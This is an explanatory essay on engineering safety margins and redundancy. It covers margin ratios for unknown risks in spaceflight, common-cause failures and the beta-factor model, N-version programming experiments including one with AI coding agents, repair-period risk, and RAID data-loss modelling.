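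Suppose an agency will accept at most a 1 in 500 chance of losing the crew on a spacecraft's first flight, and the margin ratio is 4. If the calculated risk from known causes is K, the total risk is K + 4K, or 5K, so K can be at most 1 in 2,500. A design with a calculated risk of 1 in 600 would pass if no margin were required, but its estimated total risk would be 1 in 120.

The study adapted its table of ratios from a handbook by NASA (2014). The last column here applies each ratio to the same limit of 1 in 500. In the table, "new technology" includes combining existing technology in new ways, scaling it beyond what the organisation understands, and tight coupling, where trouble in one part spreads quickly to others.

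| Margin ratio | Conditions | Evidence | Highest calculated risk allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 flights or operating cycles of the same or an equivalent system, and signs that the risk has levelled off | Shuttle, Atlas, Delta and Soyuz/Molniya after 125 flights | 1 in 500 |
| About 1 | New system with little time pressure, safety ahead of cost and schedule, inclusive management and no new technology | Delta, first 75 flights | 1 in 1,000 |
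| About 2 | New technology and at least moderate time pressure, with cost and schedule at least equal to safety and fairly hierarchical management | Atlas, first 75 flights | 1 in 1,500 |
| About 2 | New technology and significant time pressure, but with safety ahead of cost and schedule and inclusive management | Shuttle, first 75 flights, if it had already had the improvements made after Columbia | 1 in 1,500 |
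| About 4 | New technology and significant time pressure, with cost or schedule at least equal to safety and fairly hierarchical management | Shuttle, first 75 flights; loosely, reactors and human error | 1 in 2,500 |
| Up to 9 | New technology well beyond existing knowledge and extreme time pressure, with cost or schedule well ahead of safety and very hierarchical management | Soyuz/Molniya, first 75 flights | 1 in 5,000 |

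Benjamin and colleagues offer these ratios as typical magnitudes, not rules. They say the ratios apply only if the calculated risk comes from a full analysis and is consistent with results from similar systems that have long operating records. Without that condition, an analyst who left out half the known dangers would calculate a lower risk and, after multiplying it by the same ratio, get a smaller margin.

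Using a ratio also assumes that work on known dangers reduces the unknown ones in proportion. The authors defend this by pointing out that many safety improvements are general, like the redesign of control room displays after Three Mile Island. But suppose a spacecraft has a known risk of 1 in 1,000 and a hidden risk four times as large, for a total of 1 in 200. Its engineers reduce the known risk to 1 in 2,500 with fixes that each address one listed scenario. The design now meets the requirement on paper, but the hidden risk has not changed and the total is still about 1 in 227.

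### Weaknesses in the evidence

The Shuttle figure of 5 depends heavily on hindsight. The two edited entries describe boosters and foam after NASA had improved them, and an analyst in 1985 might have put down different numbers, as earlier analysts did. In 1982 one consultancy estimated the risk of losing the crew at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, which is 80 to 800 times lower than Hamlin's 1 in 12. A year later another consultancy, making more use of failure data, estimated 1 in 35, only about 3 times lower. The editing also restores only the two dangers that destroyed a Shuttle. Any danger that nobody discovered in 30 years of flights is missing from both totals, so the true ratio could be higher than 5.

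Three accidents are also a small sample. If the prediction of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years had been exactly right, there would have been about a 4% chance of three or more accidents in the period. Fukushima was counted as one event because it had one cause, but fuel melted in three reactors there. Since the prediction was for each reactor, one could reasonably count five core melts, which raises the ratio from 4 to between 6 and 7. The prediction was also for American reactors, and two of the three accidents happened elsewhere.

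Most rows of the table rest on a single launcher programme. Atlas differed from Delta in technology, deadlines and management, so the two records don't show how much each difference contributed. The second row for a ratio of 2 describes a hypothetical Shuttle programme. An earlier version by Benjamin and colleagues, from 2014, gave the same ratio for a slightly different hypothetical Shuttle programme, whose managers had made safety their top priority. The ratio of 1 for Delta conflicts with the study's own finding that known causes explained nearly all of Delta's early risk, which would make the ratio about 0.

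The evidence is also more about dangers that people knew of but misjudged, as in both Shuttle accidents, than about dangers nobody had imagined. The authors suggest that testing and experience with earlier rockets had removed most of the unimagined dangers before the Shuttle first flew. A system without that kind of history might have more of them.

Even so, in several independent records, the true risk of new and unfamiliar systems was several times the calculated risk. That is enough evidence to reject a margin ratio of 0 for such systems, but not enough to choose confidently between 2 and 4. Choosing the wrong ratio is less serious than having no margin, but it can still leave the risk too high. If designers allow for a ratio of 4 and the true ratio is 9, their spacecraft has a risk of 1 in 250, twice the limit.

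### How fast the missing risk falls

The margin can shrink as a system gains experience, because each failure or near miss exposes a danger that engineers can then remove, a process called reliability growth. Benjamin and colleagues fitted the same curve to the Shuttle, Atlas, Delta and Soyuz/Molniya. On this curve, the total risk falls by 1.8% with each flight, so it halves after about 40 flights and drops to roughly a tenth after 125. This is consistent with the number of flights required for a ratio of 0 in the table.

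Hamlin found a different pattern in the Shuttle. The risk fell in steps, after events that forced NASA to change something. It did not fall appreciably in the first 25 flights, whereas the fitted curve falls by about a third over that period. Flight experience alone did not make the Shuttle safer, because nobody had yet dealt with the faults that contributed most of the risk. A reviewer should therefore ask what the engineers have found and fixed, as well as how many times the vehicle has flown.

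Everett and Dezfuli used a model in which reliability grows more slowly to forecast the reliability of Falcon 9 after its 2015 accident. The probability of failure on flight T is αT^−β, where α is the risk on the first flight and β describes how quickly engineers remove faults. With β at 0.45, a typical value for other launchers, the risk falls by about 80% between the first flight and the 40th, but by only 27% of what remains between the 40th and the 80th.

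Falcon 9 failed after 18 successful flights. The model's average forecast for the next flight was then a 93.8% chance of success. NASA wanted the risk of losing a crew during ascent to be no more than 1 in 1,000. If the capsule's escape system saved the crew in 85% of launch failures, the rocket had to succeed 99.3% of the time to meet that limit. Even with no further failures, the average forecast would not reach 99.3% until flight 129.

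That forecast depended on assumptions made before looking at the data. The flight record alone, with its one failure at the end, suggested that the rocket was getting slightly worse, and the expectation of improvement came from the history of other launchers. The forecast now looks too pessimistic, because Falcon 9 has since flown hundreds of times with only a handful of failures. But in 2016 nobody could have shown that from 19 flights, and the people who had to approve a crewed launch needed a margin for what they could not yet know.

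### How margins erode

After a run of successes, people can erode a safety margin because they come to believe it is larger than they need. The Shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew before Challenger's last launch. The management scholars William Starbuck and Frances Milliken, whom Benjamin and colleagues cite, argue that this record gave NASA the confidence to keep fine-tuning the design until it broke. Hamlin also found that risk could rise when the programme traded safety margin for performance.

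Yet 24 successful flights are weak evidence of safety. If the risk on each flight was 1 in 12, the Shuttle had about one chance in eight of completing all 24 safely. A safe landing also doesn't show how close the vehicle came to failing unless somebody inspects it. After the first Shuttle flight, inspectors found a buckled strut near the nose, where the pressure wave from booster ignition had shaken the orbiter in an unexpected way. The mission had succeeded, but the engineers treated the damage as evidence of too little margin. Zipay and colleagues report that NASA replaced the strut and used water to dampen the wave on later flights.

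Schedule pressure also reduces margins. The investigations of both Shuttle accidents cited it, along with budget pressure. One method for estimating human error, which Benjamin and colleagues use as supporting evidence, assumes that people who are continually short of time make mistakes five times as often. A hurried programme therefore needs a larger margin than a relaxed one, but its managers have more reason to resent the time and money the margin requires.

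Margins can also shrink when people reuse a rule without its original conditions. The engineers who chose 1.4 for the Dyna-Soar booster paired it with a second factor of 1.1 against permanent bending, and intended the two to be used together. NASA programmes later accepted 1.4 with a second factor of only 1.0. Early in the Shuttle programme, engineers agreed that modifications to Air Force payloads that had already passed their tests would not need new ones if the modifications had a factor of 2.0. According to Zipay and colleagues, use of that factor spread until people cited it to justify not testing structures at all.

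Sometimes a margin shrinks for reasons outside the programme. NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam on the Shuttle's external tank because a federal directive required it. More debris then struck the orbiter, and the estimated risk of losing the crew rose by about 80%. The Shuttle's formal margins had not changed, and only reassessing the foam could have shown that the real margin had shrunk.

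### What margins cost

Extra strength usually adds weight, but giving it up saves less weight than many engineers expect. Zipay and colleagues estimate that using a safety factor of 1.4 instead of 1.5 reduces an aircraft's structural weight by about 4%, and that using 1.25 reduces it by 10.5%. When NASA's engineers were drawing up a common standard in the 1990s, they decided that going below 1.4 would not save enough weight to justify the risk.

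Removing weight from a design is expensive. The Apollo programme budgeted $10,000 for each pound it took out, and the Shuttle programme $50,000. Zipay and colleagues therefore object to arbitrary "uncertainty factors", which engineers add to the loads before they apply the factor of safety. If three teams each add 20% to the same load without telling one another, the part ends up 73% stronger than the original load required, even before engineers apply the 1.4 factor of safety.

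A margin can also create a hazard. Surfing Complexity's *Over-engineering as a safety technique* quotes the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who warned that the added weight and volume may begin to contribute to the problem they were meant to solve. Hoare was writing about software, where defensive code can contain faults of its own. Similarly, a thicker wall lets the heated vessel hold more pressure, but the wall also heats less evenly, and the resulting stress can crack it.

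Designers can sometimes gain margin by reducing the load instead of strengthening the structure. When NASA settled for a safety factor of 1.4, it compensated by updating the flight software on launch day to suit the winds, restricting how spacecraft flew during re-entry, and using instruments to check its structural models against real flights. These measures add much less weight than thicker metal, but they can fail in ways that thicker metal cannot because they depend on software, sensors and people.

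## Adding redundancy and checking that channels do not fail together

If one sensor on the heated vessel sticks because of a manufacturing defect that nobody knew about, the sensor in a second channel can still stop the heater. Redundancy can therefore protect against failures missing from the designers' list, but only if the channels fail separately. The second sensor may well have the same defect.

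Designers can't list every cause that could disable both channels. Apostolakis (1975), in *The Effect of a Certain Class of Potential Common Mode Failures*, wrote that even a simple system has too many potential causes to identify them all. Engineers instead estimate what share of the total failure rate these causes account for.

### The beta-factor model

The simplest estimate uses one number, β (beta), the fraction of a channel's failures that come from a cause shared with the other channels. The model assumes that a shared cause always makes every channel fail.

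Suppose each channel fails to act on a fraction p of the occasions when the pressure climbs too high. Shared causes account for βp, and the channel's own troubles account for (1 − β)p. Both channels fail if a shared cause strikes, or if each happens to fail for its own reasons. The channels' own troubles are independent, so their probabilities multiply:

P(both fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]²

If each of two channels fails 1 time in 100 (p) and 5% of those failures have a shared cause (β), the shared part is 0.0005 and the independent part is 0.0095² ≈ 0.00009. Both channels then fail together about 5.9 times in 10,000, compared with once in 10,000 if their failures were independent. The vessel, whose pressure climbs too high once a year, would burst about once in 1,700 years instead of once in 10,000. With three channels, the independent part is cubed instead of squared.

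| β | Two channels: times in 10,000 that both fail | Three channels: times in 10,000 that all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 5% | 5.9 | 5.0 |
| 15% | 15.7 | 15.0 |

A single channel fails 100 times in 10,000. With β at 5%, adding a second channel greatly reduces failures, but adding a third helps little. Lowering β from 5% to 1% helps far more than a third channel would. So does making each channel half as likely to fail, which reduces failures with two channels to 2.7 in 10,000.

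The model somewhat understates the benefit of the third channel, because real shared causes often disable only some channels. If half of the causes that disabled the first two left the third working, adding it would bring the figure down to about 2.5. The NRC's handbook for risk assessments also covers the alpha-factor and multiple Greek letter models, which have more parameters and can represent a cause that disables two channels of three. However, they need more data, which are often scarce.

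Apostolakis applied the same reasoning to figures Epler had assumed for a reactor's protection channels. Each channel fails by chance once in ten years, a shared cause disables all of them once in a hundred years, and the staff test them every tenth of a year. Between two tests, the probability that every channel fails by chance is 1 in 10,000 with two channels and 1 in 100 million with four. The probability of a shared failure is 1 in 1,000 in both cases. Apostolakis concluded that redundancy is meaningless beyond the point where shared failures dominate, which is 1.5 channels on these figures. This conclusion is too strong for the second channel, which still cuts the total risk about tenfold, but it is about right for the third.

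### Where values of β come from

An analyst usually takes β from a handbook and may adjust it using a checklist that covers how far apart the channels are, how similar they are and who maintains them. Many handbook values came from expert judgement or from nuclear plants, even when analysts were applying them to other kinds of systems.

In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) checked such values against about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas installations. With help from operating staff, they sorted the failures into independent and shared ones. They suggested raising the β values in the industry's 2013 handbook from 6% to 15% for pressure sensors and similar instruments, from 5% to 12% for emergency shutdown valves, and from 5% to 20% for fire dampers. With β at 15%, the vessel would burst about once in 640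 years.

The new values are uncertain too. Some installations had no shared failures in a given equipment group, while others had a great many, so an average may not describe any particular plant. The figure for fire dampers comes from only 44 failures. The values also depend on how close together in time two failures must be to count as shared. If two valves corrode in the same damp air and stick three months apart, they count as a shared failure only if the time limit is long enough to include both. An analyst would do better to calculate the risk with β at 5% and again at 20% than to rely on a single value.

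### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Identical copies of a program contain the same mistakes, which is why both of Ariane 5's guidance computers failed at once. In N-version programming, separate teams write N programs from the same specification, and the computer runs them all and uses the majority answer. Its supporters expected separate teams to make different mistakes.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this assumption with 27 students, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students could not discuss the work with each other but could consult any reference book. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set might have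 filtered out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs.

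Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons always agree in exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, which made the results differ in borderline cases. More than one programmer also forgot that when three points lie on a straight line, the angle at the chosen point can be either 0 or 180 degrees. This mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, and the first also failed on all 37 of those.

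### The objections and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming, and three former students attacked the experiment as a class project with careless methods and too little testing. They said rigorous development would have removed most of the faults. In their own later study, six teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were more reliable than those in the critics' experiments with published failure rates. Counting identical faults can also miss shared failures, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The critics had not tested for independence, but a NASA-led group had, using 20 programs from four universities and a development method close to the critics' own. It reached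 the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson. The group included one of the critics, John Kelly, and published its work as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*.

A stronger objection is that Knight and Leveson counted a three-program system as failed whenever two programs were wrong, even if they gave different wrong answers. They replied that a system which produces no answer has still failed. That is true of a flight computer that must keep steering, but where stopping is safe, different wrong answers do much less harm than matching ones. For example, two programs controlled railway signals around Gothenburg, Sweden, and any disagreement between them turned the lights red.

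Knight and Leveson claimed only that the programs' failures were not independent for the problem they tested, and said this did not make N-version programming useless. Their figures support that. The average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while the average group of three programs, deciding by vote, failed on about 40. If failures had been independent, the group would have failed on about 1. Voting therefore cut the failure rate by a factor of about 17, but assuming independence would have underestimated the remaining failure rate by a factor of about 40.

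*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. It combined different models, tools and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, when 115 such failures were expected. Many programs made the same mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they used the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the programming language helped little because the mistake was about geometry.

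Voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues count as strong evidence for the method. The gain is less impressive than it looks because voting protected mainly against one bad program, whose 10,469 failures were more than half of the total. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures. Voting did much less to prevent failures from the mistake that many programs shared.

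### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee had explained in 1985 why programs can fail together even when their authors never meet. Some inputs are simply harder than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written program fails on input x. Two teams who work separately will both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

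where E is the average and Var is the variance, a measure of how much the difficulty differs between inputs. The term (E[θ])² is what an engineer gets by multiplying the two average failure rates. The variance is never negative, so the true figure is always higher unless every input is equally hard.

Suppose a tenth of all inputs are tricky, and two programs each fail on 1 in 10 tricky inputs, independently of each other, and never on the rest. Each program then fails on 1 input in 100 overall. Multiplying the two overall rates predicts that both will fail on 1 input in 10,000. In fact both fail on 1 in 100 tricky inputs, which is 10 in every 10,000 inputs overall.

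Littlewood and Miller extended this in 1989 to teams that use deliberately different methods, A and B. The variance then gives way to a covariance:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the same inputs are hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. In the example, if method B's tricky tenth of inputs doesn't overlap with method A's, the two programs never fail together. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common cause failures*, found the same for hardware. In theory, deliberately different designs can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. But to choose methods that are hard in different places, a designer has to know what makes the problem hard. If the difficulty is in the geometry, for example, using a different programming language doesn't help.

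In hardware, harsh conditions play the role of hard inputs. In Downer's example, a 20-pound swan will strain any engine built to withstand 4-pound birds, whoever designed it. Harsh conditions are also a reason to distrust a single β. A value of 5% averages over ordinary days, when channels fail one at a time for separate reasons, and the day of a flood, when β may be close to 100%.

### United Airlines flight 232

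In July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded over Iowa. The two wing engines still gave plenty of thrust, but shrapnel had cut the pipes of all three hydraulic systems that moved the control surfaces. The systems were separate, each with its own fluid reservoir and its own spare pumps, which ran on power sources of different designs. The industry had considered losing all three impossible, so the pilots had no training for it. They steered by varying the power of the two remaining engines and crash-landed at Sioux City, where 184 of the 296 people on board survived.

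Downer uses this accident to argue that calculations based on redundancy depend on judgements nobody can test. Regulators want critical systems on airliners to fail no more than about once in a billion hours, a rate far too low to measure by testing, so engineers test each channel to a more modest level and multiply the failure probabilities. This is valid only if the channels fail independently. To confirm independence to the level regulators want, engineers would have to test the channels together for about a billion hours, which is the test they were trying to avoid. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, reach the same conclusion about separately written programs.

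Deciding whether redundant channels are separate enough is partly a matter of judgement, and experts disagree. American and European regulators had identically worded rules on segregating redundant wiring, but the Europeans interpreted "segregation" more strictly and made Boeing redesign the 747-400's wiring late in its certification. Boeing ended up building two versions of the aircraft.

Downer concedes that redundancy is useful and that airliners generally turn out about as safe as regulators predict. He credits this more to experience than to the calculations, because regulators insist that a new aircraft closely resemble earlier ones with long records. The study of Norwegian installations also partly answers him, because engineers can measure β for ordinary valves and sensors, which fail often enough. Those measurements can support a claim of one failure in a thousand, but not one in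 a billion. For a new technology, engineers have neither the measurements nor the long record.

### Redundancy that makes things worse

The beta-factor model cannot show that redundancy does harm, because every added channel lowers the calculated probability of failure at least a little. In a simple counterexample from Downer, an aircraft can fly on one engine, each engine fails on one flight in ten, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of losing the aircraft on a flight is 2.8%, counting both explosions and the loss of all power. With four engines it is 3.9%, because twice as many engines can explode. These failure rates are far too high to be realistic, but Boeing made the same argument with realistic figures for giving the 777 two engines.

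The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards at nuclear facilities, as the United States was doing after the attacks of 11 September 2001, could reduce security for three reasons. First, one of the new guards may be the threat. If one guard in 1,000 would help an attacker, a force of 20 has about a 2% chance of including such a person, and a force of 40 about 4%. Second, guards may shirk because each expects the others to be watching. Third, managers who feel well protected may take more risks elsewhere, as NASA's did because they trusted the Shuttle's second O-ring.

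Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, replied that these arguments show only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought. They do not rule out a substantial benefit from more guards, as Sagan had acknowledged. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated Sagan's three mechanisms in a generic guard force and found support for two of them. Such a simulation can show that a mechanism could work, but not how strong it is at a real plant.

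Engineers have objected too. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, complained that an earlier article in the same journal had overemphasised the pitfalls. Hoepfer, Saleh and Marais (2009), in *On the value of redundancy subject to common-cause failures*, calculated how the value of an extra component changes as shared failures become more common, and called unqualified criticism of redundancy misguided. They are right about the typical second channel. On the vessel, it prevents 94% of the failures that a single channel would allow. Sagan's warning matters more for the third guard or the fourth engine, because the benefit is small and even a minor new hazard can outweigh it.

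### Checks a designer can make

Yellman distinguishes between failures that spread from one component to another and failures with a common outside cause. Distance between components helps against both. On the DC-10, a designer could have traced the three sets of pipes through the tail and checked which ones a single burst engine would damage. On the vessel, somebody should walk the route of each cable and look for hazards like the water pipe above both cabinets. Where parts have to stay close together, a shield between them can give some of the same protection.

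Channels of different designs are less likely to share a defect. Buying the second sensor from another supplier helps, though both suppliers may use the same chip. It is better for the channels to act on different quantities, such as pressure and temperature, so that a fault specific to pressure sensors disables only one. Replacing the second switch with a relief valve would protect against more failures, since the valve also releases pressure from a chemical reaction that needs no heater. None of these changes makes the channels completely independent, because strong vibration, for example, can damage both a pressure sensor and a thermometer.

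To find shared dependencies, the designer can list everything each channel needs to work, then everything those things need, and look for entries that appear on both lists. Obvious examples are power, cooling and software. Fukushima's air-cooled generators did not need seawater, but they did need switchgear in a basement. Both of the vessel's sensors may be attached to the same short pipe, and if it clogs, both will keep showing normal pressure. People belong on the lists too. On one Lockheed L-1011, the same maintenance staff had refitted the oil lines on all three engines without their seals. Airlines that fly twin-engined aircraft far out over the ocean must now assign different people to do the same job on each engine. The part that chooses between the channels, such as a voting circuit, is often shared as well. Harry Jones of NASA's Ames Research Center (2025) also recommends avoiding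 shared control, power and location, but warns that outside events and shared weaknesses may still make channels fail together.

Testing the channels one at a time will not reveal most of these links. The crew can test for them by taking away something both channels might depend on. With the vessel cold, they could close off the short pipe, raise the pressure behind it with a pump, and see whether either switch opens. They could also cut the power to the cabinet room. Where a real test would be too dangerous, they can work through the effects of the loss on paper. A pass shows only that the channels survive that particular loss.

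When the crew finds one channel broken, they should examine the other at once, before they know the cause, since this takes almost no effort. The NRC uses similar reasoning when it finds a deficient component and adjusts its estimate of the chance that the redundant ones have failed for the same reason. If p is 1 in 100 and β is 5%, finding one of the vessel's channels broken raises the chance that the other is broken too from 1% to 5.9%. If β is 15%, the chance rises to nearly 16%.

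## Calculating the risk of the repair period

The chance of losing the heated vessel's remaining channel during a repair depends on how often channels fail and how long repairs take.

### Solving the two-channel system

This example uses the earlier rate of one failure per channel in 10,000 hours (λ = 1/10,000). It assumes that an alarm reports every failure immediately, that a repair takes 24 hours on average (τ = 24), and, for now, that the channels fail independently.

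With a first failure about every 5,000 hours, the plant runs degraded for about 24 of every 5,024 hours, or 0.5% of the time. The general formula for this share is 2λτ, which is accurate when repairs are short compared with the time between failures.

During those 24 hours the remaining channel fails with a probability of about λτ, which is 24/10,000 or 0.24%. One repair in about 420 therefore ends with both channels lost. Since a repair begins every 5,000 hours, total failure comes about once in 5,000 × 420 = 2.1 million hours, or 240 years. Pâris, Amer and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Impact of Irrecoverable Read Errors on Disk Array Reliability*, give the exact formula for a pair of disks that hold the same data. It applies equally to the vessel:

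average time to total failure = (3λ + μ) / (2λ²) ≈ 1 / (2λ²τ), where μ = 1/τ is the repair rate.

Without repairs, the pair of channels would last only 15,000 hours on average, so repair makes it last 140 times as long. Because 240 years is an average, a total failure could come much sooner. On these figures, the chance of one in the first ten years is about 4%.

Two independent faults can cause a total failure only if the second occurs before the crew repairs the first. All of the risk from independent faults therefore falls in the 0.5% of the time when the plant is running degraded, so an hour of degraded operation is about 200 times as dangerous as the average hour. Reporting only the average risk over the year hides this difference.

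### Longer repairs and a weaker survivor

Repairs can take longer than planned, for example because a spare part is out of stock. The surviving component may also fail more often than usual if it has to do the work of both, as when one of two pumps stops. The table shows what happens if either the repair time or the failure rate is ten times higher.

| Case | Share of time degraded | Chance that a repair ends in total failure | Average time to total failure |
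|---|---|---|---|
| 24-hour repair | 0.5% | 0.24% | 2.1 million hours (240 years) |
| 240-hour repair | 4.5% | 2.3% | 223,000 hours (25 years) |
| 24-hour repair, survivor fails ten times as often | 0.5% | 2.3% | 214,000 hours (24 years) |
| 240-hour repair, survivor fails ten times as often | 3.7% | 19% | 27,000 hours (3 years) |

The two changes are almost equally harmful because the risk depends on the surviving channel's failure rate multiplied by the repair time. With both changes, the pair lasts less than three times as long as a single channel.

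Managers are much more likely to notice the longer repair, since it appears in the maintenance records. A weaker survivor is hard to detect because, even at ten times the normal failure rate, it fails during only one repair in 43. A plant with two repairs a year would have such a failure about once every two decades.

### Faster repair or more diverse channels

MathPages' *Markov Models Of Dual-Redundant Systems* adds to the diagram the direct route from two working channels to none, which a common-cause failure takes, and sums the rates of the two routes. The direct route has a rate of βλ, where β is again the share of failures with a common cause. The route through the repair period has a rate of about 2λ²τ. The two are equal when

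β = 2λτ.

For the vessel this is 0.5%, the same as the share of time it spends degraded. The repair period is the larger source of total failures only if β is below 0.5%. Values based on field data are usually well above that; Hauge and colleagues, for example, suggested 12% to 20%.

With β at 5%, total failure occurs about once every 184,000 hours, and shared causes account for 92% of the cases. Halving the repair time raises the average time between total failures by 4%, to 192,000 hours, while halving β raises it by 84%, to 338,000 hours. An engineer who already repairs channels within a day should therefore usually spend any further money on making the channels more different from each other.

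But the threshold rises with the repair time. If repairs take ten days, it is 4.8%, and a plant with a β of 5% would gain about equally from either measure. Engineers should calculate 2λτ for their own equipment before choosing.

Safeguards that sit idle until something goes wrong are also an exception. Faster repair shortens the time that both of the vessel's channels are out, whatever disabled them. If the pressure climbs once a year and both channels are out for a day, the chance of a burst during the outage is about 1 in 365, and a 12-hour repair would halve it. Faster repair is therefore worth having on the vessel even if β is large. It helps a flight computer much less, because the computer is already in use when it fails.

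### Faults that nobody has noticed

All these figures assume that an alarm reports each failure. PTC's *Active Redundant Systems* describes a pair of units that each fail once in 1,000 hours and take half an hour to repair. In theory the pair lasts a million hours on average, but PTC warns that even the slightest chance of a latent fault cuts this considerably. If one failure in 100 stays hidden until the other unit fails too, for example, the average drops to about 50,000 hours.

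The repair period therefore has to include the time before anyone notices the fault. *Shelby* (2025), a design for a decentralised storage network, calculates how long a piece of data is vulnerable as the average time to detect its loss plus the average time to rebuild it. On the vessel, suppose that channels fail silently and the crew tests them once a month. A broken channel then goes unnoticed for 15 days on average, and the repair takes one more day. With this longer period, total failure happens about once every 16 years instead of once every 240.

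Halving the repair time to 12 hours would hardly change this figure. Weekly testing or an alarm would help far more. Hidden faults also raise the threshold for β to almost 8%, so a plant that has them may gain more from better detection than from more diverse channels.

### Disk arrays and the mean time to data loss

Disks are a good test of these formulas because some operators run hundreds of thousands of them and record when each one fails. Operators often combine disks into a RAID, a redundant array of inexpensive disks. In the common form that survives one failure, the array stores extra data called parity. If a disk fails, the system reads all the surviving disks, calculates the missing data, and writes it to a replacement. The array is in degraded operation until this rebuild finishes.

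For an array of n disks, any of the n can fail first and any of the remaining n − 1 can fail next. The standard formula for the mean time to data loss (MTTDL) is

MTTDL = [μ + (2n − 1)λ] / [n(n − 1)λ²] ≈ 1 / [n(n − 1)λ²τ].

With n = 2, the formula becomes the one for the vessel. *Reliability Model and Assessment of Redundant Arrays of Inexpensive Disks (RAID)* (Elerath, 2007) considers an array of eight disks that each fail once in 461,386 hours on average and take 12 hours to restore. The formula gives a mean time to double failure of 36,162 years. An operator running 1,000 such arrays for ten years would expect about 0.28 double failures in total.

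Greenan, Plank and Wylie, in *Mean time to meaningless*, consider figures like this useless as estimates. Their most basic complaint is that an average over unlimited time says little about the first ten years, which are what a designer cares about. They also object to the model underneath:

- It assumes constant failure and repair rates. Real disks do not fail at a constant rate, and a rebuild has a minimum time because the system has to read and write a fixed amount of data.
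- It has no memory. Replacing one disk in effect makes all the others new as well. In an array that can survive two failures, a second failure also wipes out the progress of the first rebuild, even if that rebuild was 90% complete.
- It ignores the size of the loss. One unreadable sector, a block of typically 512 bytes, counts the same as two dead disks.

Ignoring the age of components is most serious when they wear out together. If both of the vessel's channels were installed on the same day and reach an age at which they fail ten times as often, the risk of total failure rises a hundredfold, because the formula squares the failure rate λ.

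Greenan and colleagues proposed measuring the expected number of bytes lost per usable terabyte over a stated period. They compared several measures on an array of eight one-terabyte disks, using failure data from Elerath and Pecht and accounting for unreadable sectors. The mean time to data loss (MTTDL) was 37.6 years. A simulation over ten years gave 183 double failures per 1,000 arrays and an expected loss of 14.41 bytes per usable terabyte.

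In these results, the old model does better than the paper's title suggests. An MTTDL of 37.6 years implies about 266 losses per 1,000 arrays in ten years, which is only about one and a half times the simulated figure. Leaving out unreadable sectors makes a much larger difference. Elerath's example without them gives a similar array an MTTDL of 36,162 years, almost a thousand times as long.

The new measure gives an expected loss of 14.41 bytes per terabyte, which is about 550 bytes, or roughly one sector, per double failure. This figure seems to leave out the rare loss of two whole disks. Even at 0.28 cases per 1,000 arrays in ten years, losing a terabyte each time would add about 40 million bytes per usable terabyte to the average. A simulation with too few runs could easily miss such a rare event.

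### Simulations with latent defects

The unreadable sectors are latent faults. A scratch or a badly written track can destroy data that nobody reads for months, and the array can repair the damage from parity as long as every other disk works. But if another disk fails before the repair, the rebuild needs the damaged sector and cannot read it. Operators therefore scrub their disks with a background program that regularly reads everything and repairs whatever it cannot read.

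*Enhanced Reliability Modeling of RAID Storage Systems* (Elerath and Pecht, 2007) replaces the standard formula with a simulation. For each disk, the simulation draws random times for failure, restoration, the appearance of a latent defect and the scrubbing of that defect. Elerath's thesis gives detailed results for 1,000 arrays of eight disks over ten years. In the thesis, a double failure means either two failed disks or a failed disk and an earlier latent defect on another.

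| What the simulation includes | Double failures |
|---|---|
| Constant failure and repair rates | 0.26 |
| Failure rate that rises slowly with age | 0.16 |
| Repairs that take at least 6 hours | 0.37 |
| Rising failure rate and 6-hour minimum | 0.27 |
| Constant rates, latent defects, no scrubbing | Over 1,430 |
| Rising failure rate, 6-hour minimum, latent defects, scrubbing about every two weeks | About 280 |
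| The same, with scrubbing about every 12 hours | About 13 |

With latent defects and no scrubbing, double failures are more than 5,000 times as common as the standard formula predicts. Scrubbing every two weeks reduces the factor to about 1,000.

In the table, changing the shape of the distributions of failure and repair times changes the result by a factor of about two at most. Even the increase from 0.26 to 0.37 comes mostly from a longer average repair, about 17 hours instead of 12. These results suggest that assuming a steady failure rate is not the worst error in older models, contrary to Elerath's argument. For a system that survives one failure, the simple formula works fairly well if the average times are right and no important kind of failure is missing.

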